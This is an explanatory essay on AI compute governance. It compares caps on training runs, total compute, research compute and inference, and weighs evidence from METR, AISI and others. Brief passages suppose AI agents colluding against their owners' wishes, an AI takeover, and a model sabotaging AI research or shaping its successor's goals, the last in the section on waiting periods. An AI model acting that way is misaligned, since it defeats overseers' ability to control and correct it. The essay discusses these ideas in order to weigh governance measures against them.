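Even without an AI takeover, a society might lose control of its future by delegating too much to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. In the United States, wages make up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70% of the economy, so companies depend on people as workers and customers. Governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers. Voting and boycotts also help, but Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of dependence on people is easy to underestimate because nobody has seen a society without it.

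Suppose AI systems can do most jobs more cheaply than people. Companies that keep human workers lose to companies that don't, and most income no longer goes to workers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies use their wealth to influence policy, which makes them wealthier still. At some point people can no longer change course, and in the worst case they can't afford land, energy or food. All of this can happen without any AI rebelling or suddenly becoming more capable. Kulveit and colleagues add that making each AI system obey its designers would not prevent it.

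Compute matters here because training a human expert takes years, while making another copy of a model takes only chips. A cap on total compute would limit how much human work AI could take over, while a cap on the largest run would do so only indirectly. On the 2025 figures, the world workforce was more than a hundred times as large as OpenAI's 7 million digital workers, so OpenAI's hardware could not have replaced most human labour even if the models had been able to do every job. If the number of digital workers grew 3.4-fold a year, it would be a hundred times larger in a little under four years.

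The argument doesn't include a threshold above which total compute becomes dangerous. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. If the real economy behaved like that, a government could watch total compute grow for years and see mostly good news. FLOP are also a crude measure of how much people have handed over to AI, because a data centre may use as much compute to make videos as to decide who gets a mortgage, and only the mortgage work takes a decision away from people.

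*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticizes such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. Without it, companies could automate only the jobs current models can do, however many copies they ran. The slow route to disaster therefore depends on better models as well as more compute.

Large numbers of AI systems may also create dangers that none of them poses alone. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that developers can spread the cost of training over millions of instances, but that testers examine models one at a time. They worry about agents that fail to coordinate, agents that fight on behalf of rival owners, and agents that collude when people want them to compete. A group might also gain an ability that no member has. For example, one system that plans research, one that predicts the properties of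 molecules and one that works out how to synthesise them might together design a dangerous chemical.

Hammond and colleagues call this last idea speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no case of advanced AI agents forming a collective that posed an obvious risk. People have since begun to run agents in groups routinely. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, by June 2026 the top 1% of daily users inside the company regularly got more than 60 hours of work a day from its coding agent. That means at least two or three agents working around the clock for one person, who can hardly check everything they do.

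Even so, total compute is only a partial guide to these group dangers. Hammond and colleagues distinguish between behaviour that emerges from interaction and effects that merely add up. A million copies answering separate questions may use as much compute as a million copies negotiating with one another, but the second group is much harder to predict. The number of different models matters too, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. A sale that leaves one model running where ten ran before could therefore make simultaneous failures more likely, even though on the total-compute view it doesn't matter who holds the compute.

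### Limits on running speed

A few proposals would limit how fast AI runs as well as how much compute goes into training. The most detailed is by Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, which aims to stop companies building superintelligence. It has two levels:

| | Total compute | Running speed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must report | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second |
| Banned unless states agree to lift the cap | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

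A speed of 10^18 FLOP per second takes about 1,000 H100 chips. The total covers all the compute that went into a model's output, including data preparation and the training of any larger model whose outputs the model learned from. Chips that connect only to others on an approved list could enforce the speed limit by keeping clusters small. A regulator could also license compute in small amounts and switch a model off by declining to renew the licence.

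Both caps apply to each AI system separately, and there is no limit on the number of systems. Each copy in the earlier example uses 10^13 FLOP per second, so 10 million could work together before reaching the speed cap, and another company could run 10 million more. Aguirre describes a system as connected neural networks and other software, which leaves a regulator to decide when copies are connected. Copies that divide up one project surely count as a single system, but it is less clear whether copies that only share a customer database do.

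The caps would also do little about the long thinking that worries Ord. If the example model spends 10 million tokens on one question, it uses 10^19 FLOP, which is a hundred-millionth of the cap on total compute and, spread over an hour, far below the speed cap. Aguirre intends the caps to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts that a compute limit would have to be quite low to prevent every dangerous form of human-level AI, and relies on licensing and strict legal liability to address the remaining dangers.

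Someone who thought risk depended only on total compute would want a cap on all inference in a country or in the world. Bornstein and Bedi's cap on consumer inference comes closest, but they designed it to save energy.

### Millions of weak copies

The main objection to the total-compute view is that having more models may not matter if they are weak. Billions of pocket calculators, for example, pose no danger. If a model can't find a flaw in a bank's software, a hundred million copies working together may not find one either, and they may all get stuck at the same point. If some dangers require one very capable model, adding copies of a weak one uses compute without adding much risk, and a cap on total compute would mostly restrict harmless work.

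Defenders reply that a model too weak to be dangerous today may become dangerous later, because developers can improve it with further training, better tools or longer thinking. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models trained with 10^22 FLOP had so far appeared innocuous, but research could change this. At the threefold yearly efficiency gain they cite, a run of the same size would produce a far more capable model within a few years.

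This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ignore weak models permanently. But it also supports the opposing view's main point, because the copies become dangerous only when the model becomes capable. It suggests that a cap on total compute would go out of date much as a cap on training does. If better methods also reduced the compute needed to run a model of given ability, a government would have to keep lowering the cap to stop the AI workforce from growing. That would mean switching off copies that people already rely on at work, whereas lowering a training cap delays models that nobody has used yet. Few governments would find it easy to switch off those copies after a few years of the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

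## The case that a developer's total research compute sets the risk

Limits on training runs and on total compute both go out of date as methods improve. On the research-compute view, governments should therefore limit the research that improves the methods. A large training run only combines the results of that research. If a regulator limits only training runs, the research continues, and later runs of the same size produce more capable models.

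Supporters of this view worry most about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research, produce better AI researchers, and so improve faster and faster. Speed matters because people need time to find out how each new model goes wrong and fix it, and a year's progress in one month would leave them only that month to do so.

A simple formula describes how research compute affects that speed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes it from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

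pace of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × R^0.45

- L is research labour, whether people or AI systems do it.
- R is the compute available for experiments.

Software progress means better methods and data, whatever the size of the final run. Tadepalli points out that labour and compute are each of little use alone, because someone has to think of ideas and those ideas need testing. If a developer quadruples only its labour, software progress goes about 2.1 times as fast. Quadrupling only its compute makes progress about 1.9 times as fast, and quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. The exact exponents behind these figures are debatable, but Tadepalli's main argument doesn't depend on them.

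### Evidence from inside Anthropic

Developers rarely reveal how they divide their compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they report this split, along with how much of their research is done by AI and how well people oversee AI agents. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. In the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety work took about 6% of the company's research and development compute and AI-driven research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

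Both figures are shares of research compute, so they don't show how much of Anthropic's total compute goes to research. That share is probably large, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts research and training at more than half of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. The July figures also cover a single week and are Anthropic's own estimates.

The best outside evidence on the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain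 the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Progress sped up for reasons other than bigger training runs, which is a problem for the view that only the largest run matters. Mowshowitz's summary of the assessment, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), adds that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

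The estimate is uncertain, though. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR suggests that the drop may be because the scores understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Outsiders also largely have to trust the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

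A developer's research can also speed up without producing a dangerous model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers must be working if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation goes roughly as follows:

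1. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up.
2. Suppose both used to contribute equally and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to double, the methods must improve three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
3. If labour and experiments matter equally and experiment compute follows its old trend, research labour must rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
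4. Researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the true figure may be around ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve. Self-reports are weak evidence, but this one fits the calculation.

Tadepalli disputes the assumption about experiments in the third step. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has good reason to give them more compute for testing. Accounting for that extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, and Tadepalli concludes that this strengthens the case for restricting research compute. That seems right, but there would still be a case if METR's 80% is correct, because the AI systems that help with research also run on chips, which a cap could count too.

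### A plan to log, audit and cap research

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out such a cap in November. They work at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027. Their plan has four steps before any cap applies:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with details such as who started it, how long it ran and what code or model it used.
2. AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, after converting hours on different chips to a common unit.
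3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks.
4. An outside auditor verifies them.

Capabilities research covers experiments on algorithms and data, the generation of training data, the training of more capable models, and any internal use of AI that serves those ends. Larsen and Dean illustrate the plan with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from such research:

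| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that barely affects capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

If a company trains on its customers' conversations, the compute used for those conversations counts as capabilities research. Capabilities research then totals 66% before the change and 20% after it. Larsen and Dean assess a slightly tighter cap of 15%.

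On this view, serving customers is a safer use of chips than research because it doesn't improve the next model, unless the company trains on the answers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, add that giving outsiders access spreads power and information about what the models can do. A company that kept its best model to itself and used it only for research would have few customers who could misuse it, but it could pull far ahead before anyone else noticed.

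On the total-compute view, moving chips from research to customers doesn't reduce the danger and may increase it. The company in the example uses as much compute as before, but 2.7 times as much of it now serves customers. That could mean 2.7 times as many copies doing jobs that people used to do, the trend that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Criminals could also have access to more copies, though the company would screen more heavily for misuse.

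The two views differ partly because they concern different dangers. Larsen and Dean want to delay models that could take over, and they accept wider use of today's models to do so. That tradeoff looks good if today's models are fairly safe and the next few may not be, but much worse to someone who thinks today's models could do serious harm in large enough numbers.

### A year's delay or three days'

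Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. By contrast, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it was delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the decision.

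Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But the AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

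The same post includes estimates for waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a new model for capabilities research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
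| 60- to 90-day waiting period for each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | about a year |

Postponing one run has so little effect in the model because research continues during the delay. If methods become three times as efficient each year, six weeks of progress gives a run of the same size the effect of about 13% more compute, so the delayed AI system is better than it would have been. The developer can also keep using its chips in the meantime. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would use the six weeks for their later training.

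Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) calls this build-up of unused methods "software overhang". If a government holds back training runs but not research, capabilities may jump when it later approves a run. Before then, a rival could steal the methods and use them.

The table does not show that research caps work a hundred times better than delays to training, because the six-week delay happens once, at one company, while the cap stays in force. A government that kept delaying every large run would presumably gain more than a few days. The milestones also differ, and the waiting periods apply throughout the period of rapid progress.

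A rough calculation suggests that a year is a plausible figure for the cap's effect. Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 15% of a company's chips is a 4.4-fold reduction. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, so at that pace 15% of its capacity a year later would about equal 66% today. The cap would set research compute back by roughly a year, after which it would grow as fast as before. In Greenblatt's formula, a 4.4-fold cut in experiment compute also halves the pace of software progress if labour stays the same. But labour will grow if AI systems keep getting better at research, and a fourfold gain would be enough to cancel the cut. The cap would limit that gain somewhat, since AI systems doing research also use compute that counts towards the 15%.

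Both the year and the few days come from the AI Futures Project's models, so they aren't independent evidence. If those models overstate the importance of research compute, the cap would gain less than a year and postponing a training run would achieve more than they predict. Both errors would make the research-compute view look better than it is. Larsen and Dean say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any detail.

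Larsen and Dean also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use it to set up a more durable regime, and they suggest MIRI's draft treaty as one option. They therefore see a cap on research as a way to gain time for stricter controls, which could include a limit on the largest run.

### Whether compute limits slow discovery

Barnett, another researcher at MIRI, doubts that compute caps alone would do much to slow the development of better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett identified 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original research paper to estimate how much compute the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

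Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. The experiments behind the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight chips, which is less than a millionth of California's threshold for a single model. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so the inventors didn't have to train a model to prove that they worked. Barnett then tested various caps on compute and found that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if everyone had been limited to the compute it took to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips.

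These results count against the research-compute view, but they don't refute it. Barnett counts only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed ideas and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps in a large model. A developer that tries fifty ideas to find one good one uses compute on all fifty. The study also excludes closed models and reinforcement learning, which matters much more now than it did when developers built Llama 3. However, researchers with less compute would learn to use it more efficiently, so the caps might have blocked even fewer innovations than Barnett estimates.

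A cap could also make discoveries less frequent without making any one of them impossible. Barnett tests whether each innovation would have fitted under a cap. Larsen and Dean's cap would leave room for almost any single experiment. By Epoch AI's estimate, 15% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 260,000 H100 equivalents. Barnett projects that a typical innovation will need about 1,000 H100s in 2028, so OpenAI could run about 260 such projects at once. The cap would have to work by forcing the company to try fewer ideas or test them at a smaller scale.

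How much that would slow progress depends on how a developer chooses its experiments. A developer that runs many experiments that teach it little can drop those first and lose almost nothing, but the loss is much greater if good ideas are hard to recognise without a large test. Barnett finds some support for good ideas being hard to recognise this way, because the compute behind innovations that needed a significant amount has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate the median reaches 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and Barnett accepts that caps around that level might slow progress. But the growth may only mean that researchers use whatever compute they have.

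Barnett concludes that governments would probably need to combine compute caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions. MIRI's draft treaty does this by restricting some kinds of research directly.

### Rules for whole developers

If danger comes from a company's whole research effort, a rule that applies to one model at a time is poorly suited to addressing it. Staff, data and methods move from one model to the next, and a developer may use a model internally for months without releasing it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a legal case for regulating companies instead. Their approach would cover a developer based on its overall activity, such as its spending on AI research and development, whether or not any of its models had crossed a compute threshold.

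Unlike the existing thresholds, this would cover a company that spent billions on research but kept each training run small. The drawback is that it might miss a small company with an unusually efficient method. Ball and Ramakrishnan were concerned with which companies to regulate, which is a different question from how much compute a regulated company may use.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026), an earlier AI Futures Project proposal, would control how a company divides up all of its compute. Under one option, the government would require each frontier developer to devote at least 70% of its compute to serving customers and at least 25% to safety work. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including capabilities research, which is much stricter than the 15% cap.

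The company would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. An auditor would not need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used that compute to improve its models would have to share the improvement with its rivals. But publication could spread dangerous methods to people American regulators cannot reach.

Lifland and colleagues also suggest requiring companies to wait some time, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This targets the feedback loop in an intelligence explosion more directly. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage the research or shape its successor's goals to match its own.

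A regulator who followed any of these plans would have few companies to inspect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10 to 15% at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the five best-resourced developers at probably under half. Auditors could ignore most of the world's data centres, as long as none was secretly doing research for a company subject to the cap.

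### Defining capabilities research

A cap on capabilities research needs a test for what counts, and nobody has a precise one. Larsen and Dean would count any compute used for work that improves capabilities at all, even if the work also makes models safer. They admit there are many edge cases.

However, safety and capability often improve together. A team that teaches a model to stop inventing facts makes it both safer and easier to sell. Developers can use a test for dangerous skills to train a model in those skills. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method began partly as research on making AI do what people want, and it also helped turn language models into popular products.

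Companies would have strong reasons to exploit the vagueness. A developer could relabel capabilities research as safety work, or have another company do the research. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method couldn't withstand this pressure. In the fuller web version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, they argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a developer that reported using 15%, the most the cap allows, might really be using 21%, which is two-fifths over the cap.

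Westover and Sheffield suggest that auditors should err on the side of counting too much, classing some harmless work as capabilities research rather than letting useful research escape the cap. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does, because they want companies to spend the remaining compute on safety and to keep serving the public.

They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which is hard to reconcile with Barnett's finding that a quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP. However carefully anyone defines the categories, a cap on compute can't do much to stop a researcher who can test a good idea with little compute.

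If the boundary proves too hard to enforce, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety work. That would make the audit easier, but safety researchers would have to compete with everyone else for the same 15%. A company racing its rivals might well cut the safety researchers' share first.

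## Whether inference compute can replace training compute

Every limit on training compute relies on models trained with less compute staying weaker. If extra inference can compensate for less training, a cap on the largest run protects little, because anyone with enough inference chips can get around it. That would weaken the largest-run view and favour the total-compute view, which already counts inference. If extra inference can't compensate, the largest run still determines which abilities exist.

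*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* offers a rule of thumb for the exchange. Counting in orders of magnitude,

effective training compute = pretraining compute + 0.7 × extra inference compute

This roughly matches Ord's example, in which a 10^24 FLOP model given 10,000 times the inference performs like a 10^27 FLOP model, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The rule has no ceiling, so taken literally it implies that GPT-2 could match GPT-4 if it used about 500,000 times as much inference. Ord warns against relying on it too heavily.

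### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A user can put extra inference compute into one long attempt, in which the model reasons, checks its work and changes course when something fails, or into many attempts that each start from scratch. Ten attempts use about ten times as much compute as one of the same length.

Repeated attempts are easier to analyse. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

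1 − (1 − q)^k

| Chance per attempt (q) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Repeated attempts can make a rare success likely, but they don't help when q, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is zero. According to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), the share of problems solved at least once rises towards a ceiling of one minus the share that the model never solves. Progress can be slow if many problems have a q close to zero, because each halving of the remaining gap then multiplies the number of attempts needed by the same factor. If that factor is four, three halvings take 64 times as many attempts.

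Repeated failure can't show that a model's chance of solving a problem is exactly zero. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) collected problems that a model had failed 128 times in a row, and another 128 attempts solved about 19% of them. A model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt has an 88% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who sees only the 128 failures might wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task.

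The formula also applies only if someone can recognise the successful attempt. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) treats recognising a right answer as a separate limit from producing one, because better judging helps find a right answer among many wrong ones, but no judge can pick an answer that the model never produced. Programmers can run tests on code, and proof checkers can verify mathematics. Someone who gets a thousand laboratory protocols from a model, one of which works, has no similar quick way to find it.

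### Small models with many attempts

*Blind Spots* (2026) gave small and large models 32 attempts at each of a range of command-line tasks and checked every attempt automatically. On one set of tasks, the large model GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% in a single attempt, 17.7 points more than Tmax-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters. With 32 attempts each, Tmax-9B reached 84.0%, but GLM-5.2 also improved and still led by 8 points. On a second set, Tmax-9B with 32 attempts only matched GLM-5.2 with one.

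Much of what small models can do consists of easy tasks. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov et al., 2026) compared a 30-billion-parameter model with a 355-billion-parameter model from the same family on 500 real software problems. On problems that would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, the small model solved 62% and the large one 77%. On problems that would take more than an hour, the small model solved 2% and the large one 36%.

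There were only 45 of these hard problems, so 2% means about one. If the small model had a 2% chance of solving each problem per attempt, it would solve about 36% of them within 22 attempts. If instead it could always solve one problem and never the other 44, a million attempts would leave it at 2%. Zhou and colleagues ran each model only once per problem, so their results are consistent with either case.

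In an experiment with older models, extra inference did not raise a small model to the level of a larger one. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.1 8B, including debates between copies and votes among their answers. The model stayed below 53% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 64.3% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The most elaborate set-ups for the small model used more compute than the large one did. Voting may be part of the problem, since it can discard a right answer that only a few attempts found.

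### The exchange rate in public test data

In August 2026 Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at MIRI, published a reply to Ord that tries to measure the trade-off between training and inference compute across many models. The reply doesn't necessarily reflect MIRI's views. He combined public test results, which include the number of tokens each model used, with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main analysis covers four tests, on graduate-level science, competition mathematics, expert questions from many fields, and reasoning over long documents. For each test, he grouped the results into bands by tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this for models released in each half-year and for models with similar training compute.

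In every release period, the gains from extra tokens shrank as models used more of them, and scores eventually levelled off. Newer models generally scored higher with the same number of tokens, and their scores levelled off later. But the gain per additional token showed no consistent trend over time. Models with more training compute did better at any token budget, so a developer that wanted the top scores needed a lot of both training and inference compute.

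In a post, Ruiloba Portilla compared how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA-Diamond, the science test. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, but those token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are based on one score on one test, and the comparison mixes models from different years.

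A smaller model also uses less compute per token, so generating fourteen times the tokens takes less than fourteen times the FLOP. If both models divided their training compute between parameters and text in the usual way, the one trained with a tenth of the compute would have about a third as many parameters and use about a third as much compute per token. Fourteen times the tokens would then take only 4.6 times the FLOP. But developers don't always divide compute that way. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, but it uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. With that ratio, fourteen times the tokens would take about ten times the FLOP.

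Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson had estimated the trade in 2023. Their rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, is that a single technique can cut training compute by about one order of magnitude while raising inference compute by one to two, a range that includes both 1.2 and 1.4. They make a large exception for tasks where answers are easy to check and failure does little harm, for which a million times more inference compute might cut training compute by a factor of a thousand. They expected few economically important tasks to be like this, but hacking was one of their examples.

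The two gpt-oss models are useful to compare because OpenAI released them on the same day. The larger one scored higher at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much from extra tokens as the smaller model on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the larger model tends to have the advantage on harder tests, though each comparison rests on only two effort settings per model.

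The post's results suggest that inference replaces training less effectively on harder, longer tasks, although the post later says it is most effective there. If a small model gains less from each extra token on a hard task, extra tokens will do less to help it catch up with a larger model.

Reinforcement learning complicates the trade-off between training and inference compute because it also teaches a model to use long reasoning well. In a separate post, Ord estimated from OpenAI's charts for o1 that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and that training methods have probably improved since. It also points out that reinforcement learning has let models do some tasks that the earlier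 model could not do with any amount of inference.

### Training a model to be run many times

Some of the saving is available before training even starts. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out how a developer should design a model that it intends to run many times on each problem. They fix separate budgets for training and inference:

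- 6 × parameters × training tokens ≤ training budget
- 2 × parameters × attempts ≤ inference budget per token

A smaller model can learn from more text on the same training budget and make more attempts on the same inference budget. For example, with an inference budget of 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, a model with 70 billion parameters can make one attempt and a model with 1 billion can make 70. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models and found that the best model was much smaller than the standard recipe recommends and trained on far more text. They then trained some models this way and confirmed that these did better at a range of inference budgets.

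A developer subject to a cap on run size could therefore get more from its permitted FLOP by planning for heavy inference from the start. The size of this gain is unclear at the scale regulators care about, because all the models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, the tasks were simple, and a model was counted as successful if any of its attempts was right.

### Large token budgets on hard tasks

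The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied much longer runs. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI budgets of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. They also split the same total budget among ten shorter attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. The average gains, in percentage points or the test's own points, varied widely:

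| Test | Raising the token budget | Splitting the budget among ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 11.7 (from 1 million to 10 million) | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 (from 64,000 to 5 million) | 18.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 0.3 (from 16,000 to 10 million) | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 (from 16 million to 30 million) | 2.8 |
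| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 (from 7.3 million to 10 million) | 6.3 |

The FrontierMath gain is especially uncertain, because the test had only twelve problems and the models differed widely. Separate attempts helped most on questions that a model could answer without working in a software environment. On longer tasks, a model needed enough tokens in each attempt to make progress, so splitting the budget helped only when the budget was very large.

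On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit repeated answers raised the success rate by 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by 9 points without it. Someone who can already check answers can therefore get much more from the same model.

Cyberattacks are a clearer example of a dangerous task that benefits from long runs. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Those runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so cost alone would not deter a serious attacker.

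Older models gained less from the larger budgets. One of AISI's hardest tests is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, stopped improving before the limit of 100 million tokens, apparently because it couldn't do the remaining steps. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, also stopped improving, but only after completing most of the steps on average. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

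This is some of the best evidence that running a model for longer can't fully replace using a better one. But the evidence on training compute is indirect, because newer models also benefit from better methods and developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train each one.

AISI also found that tasks that take people longer need more tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest. A minute of human work takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour takes millions and a week takes billions. If evaluators stop runs too early, the longest tasks are the first that models fail to finish. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete cyber tasks that take people about 2 hours 80% of the time. With a limit of 50 million, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours at the same rate. A regulator who used the lower limit could approve a model for release without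 seeing what an attacker who used more tokens could do with it.

### Agents built on models below the threshold

*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, ICML 2026) makes the strongest claim for substitution, that a developer can keep its training run below a legal threshold and use inference to match the most capable models. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 and took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold.

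The example shows that a per-model threshold can miss a highly capable model, but it is weaker evidence on whether inference compute can replace training compute. R1 and o1 both use long reasoning, so R1's long reasoning alone doesn't explain how it caught up. DeepSeek may have had more efficient training methods, or o1 may not have needed much more training compute than R1.

Caparelli Piochi expects the problem to grow when developers turn models into agents. A model might score below the danger level on a cybersecurity test when it answers questions without tools. With a web browser and a place to run code, the same model could look for weak points in a network, try an attack, read about newly reported flaws and try again. One task may take hundreds of calls to the model. This example is hypothetical, but AISI's results make it plausible for models that are already fairly capable.

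The poster adds that an agent's total inference can far exceed the compute used to train its model. That can be true over many tasks, but almost certainly not for a single task. A model with 50 billion active parameters would have to process 35 trillion tokens to use as much compute as R1's training. That is 35,000 times as many tokens as in even the billion-token software runs that AISI mentions.

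Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the longest reasoning their service allows, test for dangerous abilities at that setting, and keep records of the reasoning in high-risk uses. This seems sensible for models used through the developer's servers. It is much less useful for downloaded models, because whoever runs them can choose how long they reason. The proposals also don't cover distillation, which can make a small model more capable without extra inference.

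### Using inference to make training data

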